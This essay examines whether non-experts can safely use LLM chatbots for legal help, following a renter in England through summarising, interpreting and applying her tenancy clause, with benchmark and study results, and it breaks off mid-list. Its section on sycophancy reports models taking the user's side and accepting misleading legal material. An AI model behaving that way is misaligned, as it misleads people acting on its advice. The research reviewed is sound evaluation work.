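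Users can assess some ideas without help. If the suggestion is to ask whether the landlord would accept a replacement tenant, a renter can see what asking involves, and she loses little if the answer is no. But unless she knows the law, she can't judge a suggestion to stop paying rent because a clause is void, and she may not be able to undo the consequences of following it.

Waiting can also be harmful if a deadline is close, and a model can't warn the user about the deadline without the date of the dispute.

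Assessing suggested ideas removes the bad ones but doesn't necessarily add the ones that are missing. In *TriBench-Ko*, the hardest of the four tasks was picking the relevant precedents from a list of candidates, and models were more likely to miss an important case than to include an irrelevant one. A solicitor who reads a renter's list of questions may notice that the most important one is missing, but a renter working alone probably won't, and a long list can make her more confident that she has covered everything.

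### The renter's clause

The renter with the 12-month agreement can ask for both a summary and a list of questions. Suppose the clause reads "The Tenant may not end this tenancy before the expiry of the Term", and the chatbot produces this summary:

> Under this clause, you may not end the tenancy before the 12 months are over.

She compares the summary with the clause in the agreement and correctly finds that they match, so she has met the condition for a safe summary. But she still doesn't know whether she can leave, because the comparison can show only that the summary is faithful to the clause.

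She then asks what she should find out, and the chatbot suggests four questions:

- Does this clause bind me, given the kind of tenancy I have and when it began?
- Does any other clause let me leave early?
- If I can leave, how much notice must I give, and in what form?
- Would the landlord agree to end the tenancy early, and what should we put in writing?

This is a useful list. She can look for another clause herself, although its wording may need interpreting, and she can ask the landlord whether he would agree. She needs someone who knows the law to answer the questions about the clause and the notice.

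Even when the model does exactly what the tenant asks and makes no errors, she can mistake its summary or its list of questions for an answer. If the summary says "the agreement doesn't allow it", she may read that as "I'm not allowed", then stay and pay up to £9,600 for a flat she no longer wants. If the list includes "Does this clause bind me?", she may take the question as a hint that it doesn't, and move out.

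The chat format makes the mistake easy. After the summary, she can type "So am I stuck?" and get a reply in the same window and the same confident style. But she is now asking the model to interpret a clause, so checking the reply against her agreement is no longer enough to verify it.

### How AI tools compare with lawyers on each task

If summarising is easier for models than interpreting or applying the law, tests that compare tasks should show it. The February 2025 study by Vals is useful here because it used the same method for several tasks. It compared four AI tools made for lawyers with a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI and thought they were doing ordinary client work. Law firms supplied the questions and the elements that a correct answer should contain.

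For most tasks, the score was the percentage of expected elements that an answer contained. An LLM marked the answers, receiving each element separately along with a reference answer, so it didn't have to determine what was important. This made omissions much easier to detect.

Vals AI tested legal research separately in *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. ChatGPT, three legal research products and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions on US law. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 per cent, and presentation for 10 per cent.

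| Task | AI tools (%) | Lawyers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 72.7–94.8 | 70.1 |
| Summarising a document | 58.9–77.2 | 50.3 |
| Revising contracts and explaining changes | 53.6–65.0 | 79.7 |
| Legal research (separate study and scoring) | 74–78 | 69 |

*AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that the AI products in the research study averaged 80 per cent for accuracy alone, compared with 71 per cent for the lawyers. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, but its sources were weaker.

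The companies chose whether to take part in Vals's studies and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the tasks in the February report after Vals had written the report. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part in the research study and then kept its results private. Vals also discloses that at least one participant in each study is a customer. The published scores may therefore make the industry's tools look better than they are. The February report gives the better tool's score for revising contracts as 65.0 per cent in one place and 59.4 per cent in another, both below the lawyers' score.

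These results only partly support the claimed contrast. As it predicts, the tools beat the lawyers at summarising and did worse than them at revising contracts. But the tools got their highest scores on questions about documents, and some of those questions required more than a summary. One was about what to do if an employee says they can't work on certain weekdays for religious reasons, which sounds much like a request for advice. The tools had the official guidance to work from, which may matter more than whether the task counts as summarising or advising.

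Even the best summarising tool, which outscored the lawyers, left out almost 23 per cent of the elements that the law firms expected. The lawyers scored low partly because they tend to write short answers, and the scoring rewarded answers that included more.

LegalBenchmarks.ai tested contract drafting in 2025 and found that lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for the best AI tool, according to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025). AI tools can therefore do worse than lawyers at revising contracts but better at drafting them, although both tasks require legal judgement.

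*AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study that further challenges the contrast. Sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or an LLM had written them. The LLM's answers won 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. However, the study tested LLMs as tutors for students, and a student's question usually contains all the facts needed to answer it.

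Two companies published results in 2026 that fit the contrast better. Ivo, which sells contract software, had three attorneys score out of ten the reviews of 19 contracts (Ivo, 2026). A lawyer's reviews scored 4.56, those by Ivo's product 4.52, and those by Claude for Word, a more general tool, 3.50. The test included only one lawyer, and Ivo was evaluating its own product.

Percipient's *AI Legal Performance Is Converging on Routine Work* (2026), a press release from a legal services company, reports that nine of ten model variants scored within eight points of one another on document review, but the gap between models reached 37 points on deciding whether an insurance policy covers a claim. If that is right, a non-expert's choice of chatbot matters much more for analysis than for routine document work. The best models may still do the analysis well, since the gap only measures how much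 models differ.

The strongest current models do well on some tests of legal reasoning. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* reports that the leading models scored between 88 and 89 per cent in October 2026. LegalBench includes questions on applying rules and interpreting legal text, but most need only a multiple-choice or short answer, whereas a renter's question is much more open.

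These tests don't show that models make fewer errors when they summarise than when they interpret or advise. The better argument for calling summaries and ideas safer is that users can check them, but none of the tests measured whether non-experts do. The tests relied on legal experts or on answers prepared in advance to judge the models' output.

Vals and NextLadder Ventures have since tested 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, the models explained the law better than they directed people to local services, where they met only 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. A renter who asks a chatbot for ideas may therefore get a good list of questions but not learn who near her could answer them.

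## Interpreting contract clauses and statutes

If the renter asks "So am I stuck?" about the clause that forbids her from leaving early, a chatbot could reply:

> Yes. Your agreement doesn't allow you to end the tenancy before the 12 months are over, so you will owe rent until June 2027.

The words before "so" describe the clause accurately. The words after it make a claim about the law that has been wrong for most private renters in England since 1 May 2026.

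### Ordinary meaning, legal meaning and legal effect

Someone interpreting a clause may have to work out separately what the words ordinarily mean, what they mean in law, and whether the clause has any effect.

Ordinary meaning is how a competent speaker of the language would understand the words. Legal meaning can differ because another clause may define a term in an unusual way, or courts may have settled what a standard phrase means. Legal effect is whether the law gives the clause any force. Parliament can override even a clearly written term, and there may be no sign of this in the agreement.

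| Question | What the renter needs to answer it | Answer for her clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | The clause and a knowledge of English | She cannot leave before the 12 months are over |
| Legal meaning | The rest of the agreement and any court decisions on similar terms | The same, unless a definition or another clause changes it |
| Legal effect | The current law on her kind of tenancy | The 12-month limit does not bind her, and she can leave on two months' notice |

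The chatbot's reply uses the word "so" to go from the clause's ordinary meaning to its legal effect. Readers can easily miss this step because it is harmless for many clauses. If the agreement sets the rent at £1,200, the tenant almost certainly owes £1,200.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that LLMs can produce persuasive legal prose without the legal reasoning that such prose used to require. The paper is about judges, but a renter is less likely than a judge to notice that the reasoning is missing.

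As a rough check, she can see whether the chatbot's answer cites a source outside her agreement, such as a statute or a court decision. The agreement alone can't show that the clause binds her. An answer that does cite a statute may still be wrong.

### The effect of the renter's clause

According to the UK government's *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants*, anyone who agrees a new tenancy with a private landlord in England on or after 1 May 2026 gets an assured periodic tenancy, which rolls on from month to month or week to week. If the agreement contains an end date, "this will no longer apply". *Private tenancy agreements*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, also says the tenancy is periodic even if the tenant signs a fixed-term contract after that date.

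The renter signed in June 2026. If she has an assured tenancy, which depends on facts about her and her landlord, she can leave by giving two months' written notice. She would owe £2,400 in rent for those two months instead of £9,600 for the remaining eight, so relying on the chatbot's inference could cost her £7,200.

Even the official guidance needs some interpreting. It tells tenants to give notice "on the day when the rent is due or the day before", which sounds as if they must send it then. The law firm Pinsent Masons instead says the notice normally has to expire at the end of a rent period. In its worked example, Shelter advises a tenant to send his notice a few days early, which fits the law firm's reading better. If the renter narrowly misses a rent date, she may have to pay rent for nearly three months.

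Tenants do not always benefit when the new law overrides a clause. An older agreement may let them leave on one month's notice, but Shelter warns that they now usually have to give two. In its worked example, Leroy signed a fixed term that ends on 1 August 2026 and plans to move out that day. He has to give notice by 1 June unless his landlord agrees to a shorter period, though the agreement might lead him to think he can leave without giving notice.

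A model could easily get all this wrong, because much of its training text was correct when written but is now out of date. A government press release, *When will the Renters' Right Act come into force?*, calls the changes the most significant in nearly 40 years. An older version of the *Housing Act 1988* (1988) refers to "an assured tenancy which is a fixed term tenancy", a combination that private landlords can no longer create. Newham Council's *Renters’ Rights Act 2025* says most tenancies used to run for a fixed 6 or 12 months, so decades of guides and forum posts treat a clause like hers as binding. New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2026) reports that the order bringing the new rules into force dates from only a fortnight before they started, so a model trained before then could at best have learned that the change was coming.

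Web search helps if it finds the right page. Landlord Advice's *Renters Rights Act 2025*, evidently written before the start date, tells landlords that they "can still use fixed-term ASTs for the time being" (assured shorthold tenancies, the usual private tenancies before the change). Hauzo's *Tenancy Changes* cites the Act but contradicts itself. It gives 15 June 2026 as the conversion date for a tenancy that expires that day, but elsewhere gives 1 May for every existing tenancy. A chatbot's search could return either of these pages, or it could find the government's page and lead to a correct answer.

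Readers of a statute also have to check whether it is in force. Parliament passed the Renters' Rights Act in 2025, but a tenant who relied on its wording in March 2026 would have used rules that were not yet in force. Shelter's list of changes still had no start date for some parts of the Act, including the abolition of assured shorthold tenancies in the public sector.

### The case for LLM interpretation

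Some scholars and judges think LLMs can interpret legal text well enough for courts to use them. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) found the actual agreements from well-known contract cases and asked models the disputed questions. They argued that models can help courts find the ordinary meaning of a term in context, measure how ambiguous it is and fill gaps in an agreement.

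One case concerned a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage until a spouse filed for divorce. The dispute was over which petition counted if a spouse withdrew the first and another followed years later. Grimmelman and colleagues recount that the model gave "second" a probability of 94.72 per cent and "first" 0.68 per cent.

Cost is a large part of the argument. Surveys of how people understand a phrase are expensive, while anyone can ask a model, perhaps even before a dispute reaches court. Arbel and Hoffman call their approach a "workable, workmanlike method" for courts and parties with limited resources, and they do not propose to replace judges.

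Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit took up the idea in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). The dispute was whether a contractor's insurance for landscaping work covered a claim about an in-ground trampoline he had installed. EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces the opinion, in which Newsom writes that trying to define "landscaping" left him "frustrated and stuck". He had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether installing such a trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both said yes. Newsom reasoned that models learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to gossip magazines, and so can predict how ordinary people use words.

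Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), which concerned a rule that lengthens a robber's sentence if he "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what the phrase means. The wording of the answers varied, but they consistently described physical restraint as involving some tangible force, either by bodily contact or with a device.

Both cases show that ordinary meaning can be a limited guide to the law. In *Snell* the majority decided the case without ruling on what "landscaping" means. In *Deleon* the court applied the longer sentence to a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. A defendant who relied on the models' definition would have expected the shorter one.

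Even if Newsom, Arbel and Hoffman are right about ordinary meaning, their argument doesn't help the renter much, because the renter had no trouble understanding what "may not end this tenancy" means in English. A judge who asks a model about "landscaping" has also read both sides' arguments, knows which law governs the policy and decides how much weight to give the answer.

### What a model's answer is evidence of

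Newsom assumes that a model's answer reflects how people use a word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Prompting from the bench*. They think a model is more likely to imitate what people write about words in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions. If so, its answer is more like a paraphrased dictionary entry than a survey of speakers.

Grimmelman and colleagues argue that a method can give consistent answers and still measure the wrong thing. Their example is a survey that asks breakfast cereal eaters to estimate the temperature of the sun's surface. A larger sample would make the average more stable, but the survey would still only measure what people believe.

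### Experiments on changes in wording

Arbel and Hoffman tested their questions with 20 machine-written paraphrases. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the law professor Jonathan Choi tested five of Arbel and Hoffman's contract disputes with 2,000 paraphrases each and found that several models' answers varied considerably with the wording.

Choi's paraphrases sometimes changed the substance of a question. Purushothama and colleagues therefore kept the facts fixed and changed only the form of the question. They used 138 short insurance disputes that Waldon and others had put to more than 1,300 Americans. In one, Steve's policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident damages the GPS device in his car. The researchers asked 15 models whether each policy covered the loss, using nine wordings. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some asked whether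 the model agreed with a statement, and some added a "not".

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave each of the two possible answers at least once across nine wordings of the question. On the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer for all 138 disputes, regardless of the policy's terms.

The first of these results is less serious than it sounds. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse many people too, and the researchers did not test people on them. Most of the models were small, and several had not been trained to answer questions. GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

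GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plainest wording, its probabilities predicted the majority human view 83 per cent of the time, using a cut-off set from those same human answers. Always predicting "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. One of its stranger mistakes involved a policy that covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. An artist had filled her bathtub with paint, which leaked when the tub cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of people thought the damage was covered.

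Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, so the objection that a small change in the question flips the answer is weaker than it was in 2024, at least for the best models. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5 in reasoning mode was fairly robust to such changes, but its answers still did not match human judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports similar early results for state-of-the-art models, whose answers correlate with human answers to some degree but can still include an implausible yes or no.

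Some studies support using LLMs to interpret legal language. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, compared models with judges, lawyers and laypeople on language from real US cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of the items, and on 83 per cent of those with a clear lay majority. He concluded that models can track the majority view at least as reliably as courts do. Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, had GPT-4o imitate the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey on what counts as a vehicle, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. However, the survey covered only one word, and the model may have seen the published results in training.

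The two sides differ less on accuracy than on what they conclude from it. Martínez considers accuracy of around 80 per cent competitive with a court, while Purushothama and colleagues see a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time without reliable warning. The lack of warning matters more to a non-expert than the average accuracy, because she is relying on a single answer about a single clause.

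All these experiments measure agreement with ordinary readers, whereas *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined legal meaning. It tested GPT-5.4 on cases under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Without being told how to reason, the model went through the court's four-step test in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of cases, and raters judged the completeness of its reasoning to be between average and good. But its accuracy in predicting the outcome reflected which outcome was more common, not the legal test. If a court finds a violation in 80 cases out of 100, a model that always predicts a violation will be right 80 per cent of the time, whatever its reasoning. A reader who saw the four steps in order would have little reason to suspect that the model's accuracy didn't come from applying them.

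### Lawyers disagree about clauses too

Lawyers also disagree about what contracts mean, so it may seem unfair to criticise models for unstable or unusual readings. A client who consults one solicitor might have received a different opinion from another.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) supports part of this objection. It reports that people's answers to such questions differ from one another far more than models' answers do. In its reanalysis of Choi's data, the answers from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while the typical individual's answer differed from it by 21 to 23 points. On this measure, asking one of these models is about as good as asking one randomly chosen person. That is a reasonable defence of a model's reading of ordinary English, but matching a randomly chosen person is a low standard for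 legal advice.

Agreement between models can also mislead. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable in law. The models' answers were usually in line with people's answers, but they clustered tightly where people's varied widely. Suppose a clause lets a landlord visit at "reasonable times", and 60 out of 100 people think 7 pm is reasonable. A chatbot that always answers yes gives the majority view, but its answer doesn't show that 40 people disagree. A renter who gets the same answer from two more chatbots may conclude that the matter is settled.

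Her wording can also hide a disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom worded his question about the trampoline as if it had one correct answer. "So am I stuck?" is worded the same way and invites a yes or a no.

Probabilities like the 94.72 per cent for the prenuptial agreement would not solve this. They measure how likely a word is to come next, not how likely the answer is to be right, and chatbot users do not normally see them. Arbel and Hoffman themselves warn against taking them literally.

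The renter could instead ask for the arguments on each side. *Speaking of Language* suggests that this is probably the best use of LLMs in interpretation, provided that a judge critically evaluates every claim. She can't evaluate the claims as a judge would, but she may still be able to use the arguments. If the landlord's side looks at all doubtful, she can try to negotiate or ask an adviser. She needs only a rough probability to decide, because with £7,200 at stake, a £240 hour with a solicitor is worth buying if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of saving her the whole sum.

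Asking for both sides can mislead when the law is clear. Lawyers may reasonably disagree about "landscaping" or "reasonable times", but the official guidance leaves no room for disagreement about whether an assured tenancy can have an end date. A chatbot's confident wrong answer on that point can't be defended as a reasonable interpretation. If the renter asks for the best arguments that the clause binds her, the chatbot may produce some and make a settled question look open.

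She would do better to ask "Does the law in England let me leave despite this clause, and which official page confirms it?" She could then open the government's guidance and find the rule in a few minutes. The same page lists renters who fall under different rules, including lodgers and people in student halls, so she would still have to check whether she is one of them.

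## Applying the law to one person's facts

Suppose the renter describes her agreement to a chatbot that has up-to-date information. It replies that she can leave on two months' notice and will owe £2,400 in rent. This is correct for most private renters but may be wrong for her, because her landlord lives in the house, which she has not mentioned.

That right comes with an assured tenancy, which someone who rents a room in her landlord's own home may not have. Without one, the clause that forbids her from leaving early may bind her. She could then owe £9,600 for the remaining eight months, less any reduction if the landlord relets the room.

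The same answer can therefore be right for one renter and wrong for another with an identical agreement. A chatbot with outdated training might have answered that both were stuck, which would have been closer to the truth for the second renter, but only by chance.

She could have answered at once if asked, "Does your landlord live there?" She did not mention it herself because where a landlord lives seems unrelated to how long an agreement lasts.

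### The steps an adviser takes

A housing adviser would go through roughly eight steps to answer her question.

| Step | What the adviser needs to settle | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Is the home in England, and when did she sign? | The renter or her agreement |
| Relevant facts | Does the landlord live there, and is it his main home? Has anyone else signed? | Mostly the renter |
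| Issue | Is this about ending a tenancy, or about a lodger's contract? | Legal knowledge, once the facts are known |
| Rule and exceptions | How much notice does the law require, and who falls outside the rule? | The law |
| Application | Does her living arrangement fit the exception? | The law and the renter's facts |
| Deadline | On which day must the notice arrive? | The law and the rent dates in the agreement |
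| Remedy | What would she owe, and what could the landlord claim? | The law, the agreement and any reletting |
| Whether to act | Would he release her if she asked? | The renter's knowledge of him, and the adviser's experience |

A mistake at an early step carries through to the later ones. If a model got each of the eight steps right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right about 66 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes are not independent and some do not affect the outcome.

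A chatbot can look up the rule and read the rent dates in an uploaded agreement, but the renter has to tell it where the landlord lives.

The last step also depends on facts that users may not think to mention, such as whether the other side has a lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit users' accounts of using AI for legal problems. Users described a favourable outcome in 50.0 per cent of disputes where neither side had a lawyer and in 25.8 per cent of those where the opponent had one. Nobody verified these outcomes, and opponents may hire lawyers mainly for harder cases. Even so, an adviser would want to know whether the opponent had a lawyer before recommending that someone pursue a dispute.

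### Tests that supply all the facts

In an exam, the examiners supply the facts, so the result shows how well a model handles the remaining steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had access to a collection of statutes and past decisions.

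| Model | Knowledge test (out of 100) | Written decision (out of 100, pass mark 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 70 | 8 |

Claude's score of 40 understates its knowledge, because a limit on requests let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions. It got 20 of those 30 right. The scores of 70 and 74 are reasonable, but the examiners had expected more than 90.

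The written part of the exam required a reasoned decision on a set of facts, and none of the three models passed. All scored zero for their use of legal provisions. They had less trouble with the facts. In a separate test on 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as dates and fees with about 98 per cent accuracy. Its factual findings in the exam were also generally accurate, but the examiners said it had "invented a problem not present in the case".

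The models were from 2025 and had one attempt each, and the examiners rewarded reasoning far more than the result. They gave Claude's decision only 30 points, although they thought it was largely correct. A renter cares mainly about whether the result is right, so in that respect she would mark less strictly than the examiners did.

In a newer test, *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 432 Chinese civil judgments into conversations between a client and an adviser, and asked ten models to predict whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. Given complete facts, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.646 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the court and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That score leaves room for many wrong predictions, but it is hard to judge how good it is without a score for human lawyers on the same cases.

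Models seem to do better at finding the issues in a complete file. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, gave five models from early 2024 the documents from a dispute about insects in a hotel's juice. Law students rated the models' summaries of the facts and issues slightly above one by a lawyer with a year's experience. The comparison is weak because it used only one junior lawyer. The file also included a formal complaint and the hotel's reply, so both sides had already picked out the facts that mattered to them.

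### Facts that users leave out

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well people without legal training pick out the facts that matter. Eight law students and eight students of other subjects read about 50 real cases, spending two minutes on each. They then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were bringing the claim. Experts had identified two decisive details in each case.

The students without legal training left out at least one decisive detail in 44 per cent of their messages (176 of 400), compared with 21 per cent (83 of 400) for the law students. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, so the difference seems to lie in what they chose to include. People probably remember their own disputes better than a case they read for two minutes, but a real dispute also gives them many more facts to choose from.

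The researchers then gave messages with missing details to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Depending on the model, only 4.2 to 7.3 per cent of the answers stated that the information was insufficient. Another 27 to 35 per cent gave general advice that covered the different possibilities. Such advice would have been enough for the renter if it covered landlords who live in the home. The remaining answers, roughly 60 to 68 per cent, either predicted the result or gave general advice that did not account for the missing details.

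In one example, a farmer took a neighbour's sheep after her animals ate his crops. The police mediated, and the farmer and the neighbour signed a document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he asked whether he could sue for their value. He did not say what the document contained, and it might have given her the cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 told him that he could "absolutely sue her" and advised him to take his papers to the local court.

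### An experiment with members of the public

If users leave out important facts, a model should do worse with them than it does alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found this in a randomised experiment on medical advice with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of someone's symptoms and circumstances, then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

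| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The loss happened in two places. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, and participants often left it out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added to it.

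Small differences in what users wrote could also greatly change the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on legal advice. The closest is perhaps *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), in which participants rated how willing they were to act on advice about cases the researchers had written. Participants did not have to describe a problem themselves, so the study could not show which facts they would have left out.

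The medical experiment's result probably holds in law too, though the effect is probably not the same size. Some differences favour legal users. A renter can upload her whole agreement, while a patient has to describe a headache. The renter also usually has days to ask follow-up questions, and current chatbots are much better than the 2024 models in the experiment.

Other differences suggest that people seeking legal advice would do worse. The participants had a written description that contained the important facts, and many still left some out. The renter has no such description, and the fact that her landlord lives downstairs may not be in her agreement. People also have some idea that a sudden, severe headache matters, but few would guess that where a landlord lives matters.

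### One-sided accounts and sycophancy

Users can also give a chatbot facts that the other side would dispute. The renter might write, "My landlord said I could leave whenever I liked." The landlord may remember the conversation differently, and the renter may have no record of it. A lawyer also hears only the client's side at first, but will normally ask what the other side would say and what the client can prove.

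*DLawBench* (2026) paired the client's version of each fact with the court's findings in 461 Chinese and US court cases. It classed 3,800 of the 5,532 pairs, or 69 per cent, as disputed. The share would probably be lower among chatbot users, because cases that end in a judgment involve more disagreement than most everyday problems.

Sycophancy can make a one-sided account more misleading. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models on factual questions accompanied by statements in favour of a wrong answer. The statements still influenced the models when the models were no longer acting directly as the user's assistant. Some apparent flattery may therefore come from models treating whatever is in the conversation as evidence. If so, asking for an honest answer may not help a renter whose question contains a false assumption.

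A model's answer can change with the wording of a question even when the facts stay the same. *SyPS* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether they were wrong to want payment for "emotional labor". The model judged them to be wrong when the question was neutral, but took their side when the user worded it to seek validation. By analogy, "I'm not really stuck here, am I?" may get a different answer from "Am I bound by this agreement?"

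Few studies directly measure sycophancy towards people with legal problems. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) examines a related problem, whether models accept misleading legal material that looks authoritative. GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model, scored 13.4 per cent for resistance to such material, while the much smaller Qwen-3 8B scored 20.3 per cent. Neither is among today's leading chatbots, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that the larger model was easier to mislead.

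The renter could run into this problem if she pastes in a letter from her landlord that misstates the law. The same research found that models were less likely to support false authorities when the task was to identify what was false. She may therefore be safer asking which legal claims in the letter are wrong than asking whether she has to do what it says.

Some biases can work against the user. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found that models' answers about what is reasonable tended to be more favourable to governments and companies than people's answers. A tenant in a dispute with a large property company could therefore get an answer that assumes her account is accurate but underestimates her chances.

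### Facts that should not affect the answer

A chatbot may also respond to facts that the law treats as irrelevant. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models how divorcing parents should divide their children's time under Czech law, which does not distinguish between mothers and fathers in the care of children. In each version, one parent had a problem such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in some versions and "Parent1" and "Parent2" in others, with the same circumstances.

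The table shows the average share of time that each model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 48.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 38.5% | 40.7% | 41.6% |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam. Part of the difference could be legitimate, because Eve had taken parental leave and their circumstances differed in other ways. Comparing Eve with Parent2 removes those differences, and three of the four models still gave Eve more time.

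The results are preliminary, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The large gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 calls for particular caution. When the problem was moving the children to another city without consent, the model gave Adam a 29.1 per cent share of the time and Eve 70.0 per cent. These figures add up to nearly 100, which could happen if the model sometimes gave the parents' shares in the opposite order. This is hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the raw answers.

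Czech courts also awarded sole custody to the mother in 64.5 per cent of cases in 2024. A model that favours Eve might therefore reflect what courts do, even though the written law is neutral. A father who reads such an answer cannot tell whether it states the law, predicts the court's decision or shows bias. He could ask again without mentioning which parent is the mother and see whether the answer changes.

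### Do clarifying questions solve the problem?

Newer models may ask for missing facts, as a good adviser would. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling each of several current models to ask a question whenever it needed more information, for up to three rounds. Another LLM played the client and answered from the case file. The scores below measure agreement with the court, as before.

| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Complete facts |
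|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions helped all three models, but Claude Opus 5 recovered only about 40 per cent of what it had lost through the missing facts, and the other two recovered 26 to 30 per cent. When the researchers constructed conversations in which the questions missed the decisive facts, the models did worse than if they had asked nothing. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.431 to 0.386.

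Even when the researchers required Claude Opus 5 to ask questions, it asked no useful ones within two rounds in 26 per cent of the consultations. The three models in the table did worst in disputes about an amount of money, which is what the renter most needs to know.

The gains could be smaller with real users, because the simulated client was cooperative and had the facts ready. When Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with LLMs playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. But the interview lasted only three rounds, and a chatbot that asked ten questions might recover more if the user was willing to answer them.

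Some older tools avoid the problem by asking everyone the same questions. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a method in which designers use legislation and past cases to work out which facts matter, then build them into a questionnaire. Thousands of people have used the first version, which covers disputes between landlords and tenants. A similar questionnaire for England could ask every renter whether the landlord lives in the home. But it would cover only the problems its designers had foreseen, and someone would have to update it whenever the law changed.

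*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models dating from 2023 onwards and found that newer ones increasingly did work that US courts reserve for lawyers. They also recommended a lawyer less often in high-stakes matters, so a renter may need a lawyer even if a chatbot doesn't suggest one.

She can ask the chatbot for the missing facts: "Which facts about me, my landlord or the property would change this answer?" She does not need to know in advance that it matters where her landlord lives, only to recognise her own situation if the chatbot mentions it. If the chatbot's list leaves out resident landlords, she will be no better off.

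## Whether non-experts notice errors, and how far they rely on the advice

Suppose a chatbot tells the renter that she can leave on two months' notice, and the answer is wrong because her landlord lives in the house. She loses nothing if she finds this out before she moves. The argument for expert review depends on the assumption that she won't find out and will act on the answer.

The claim that non-experts can't tell good legal advice from bad could refer to any of four abilities:

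- telling a chatbot's text from a lawyer's
- judging whether the advice is correct
- knowing when an answer needs checking
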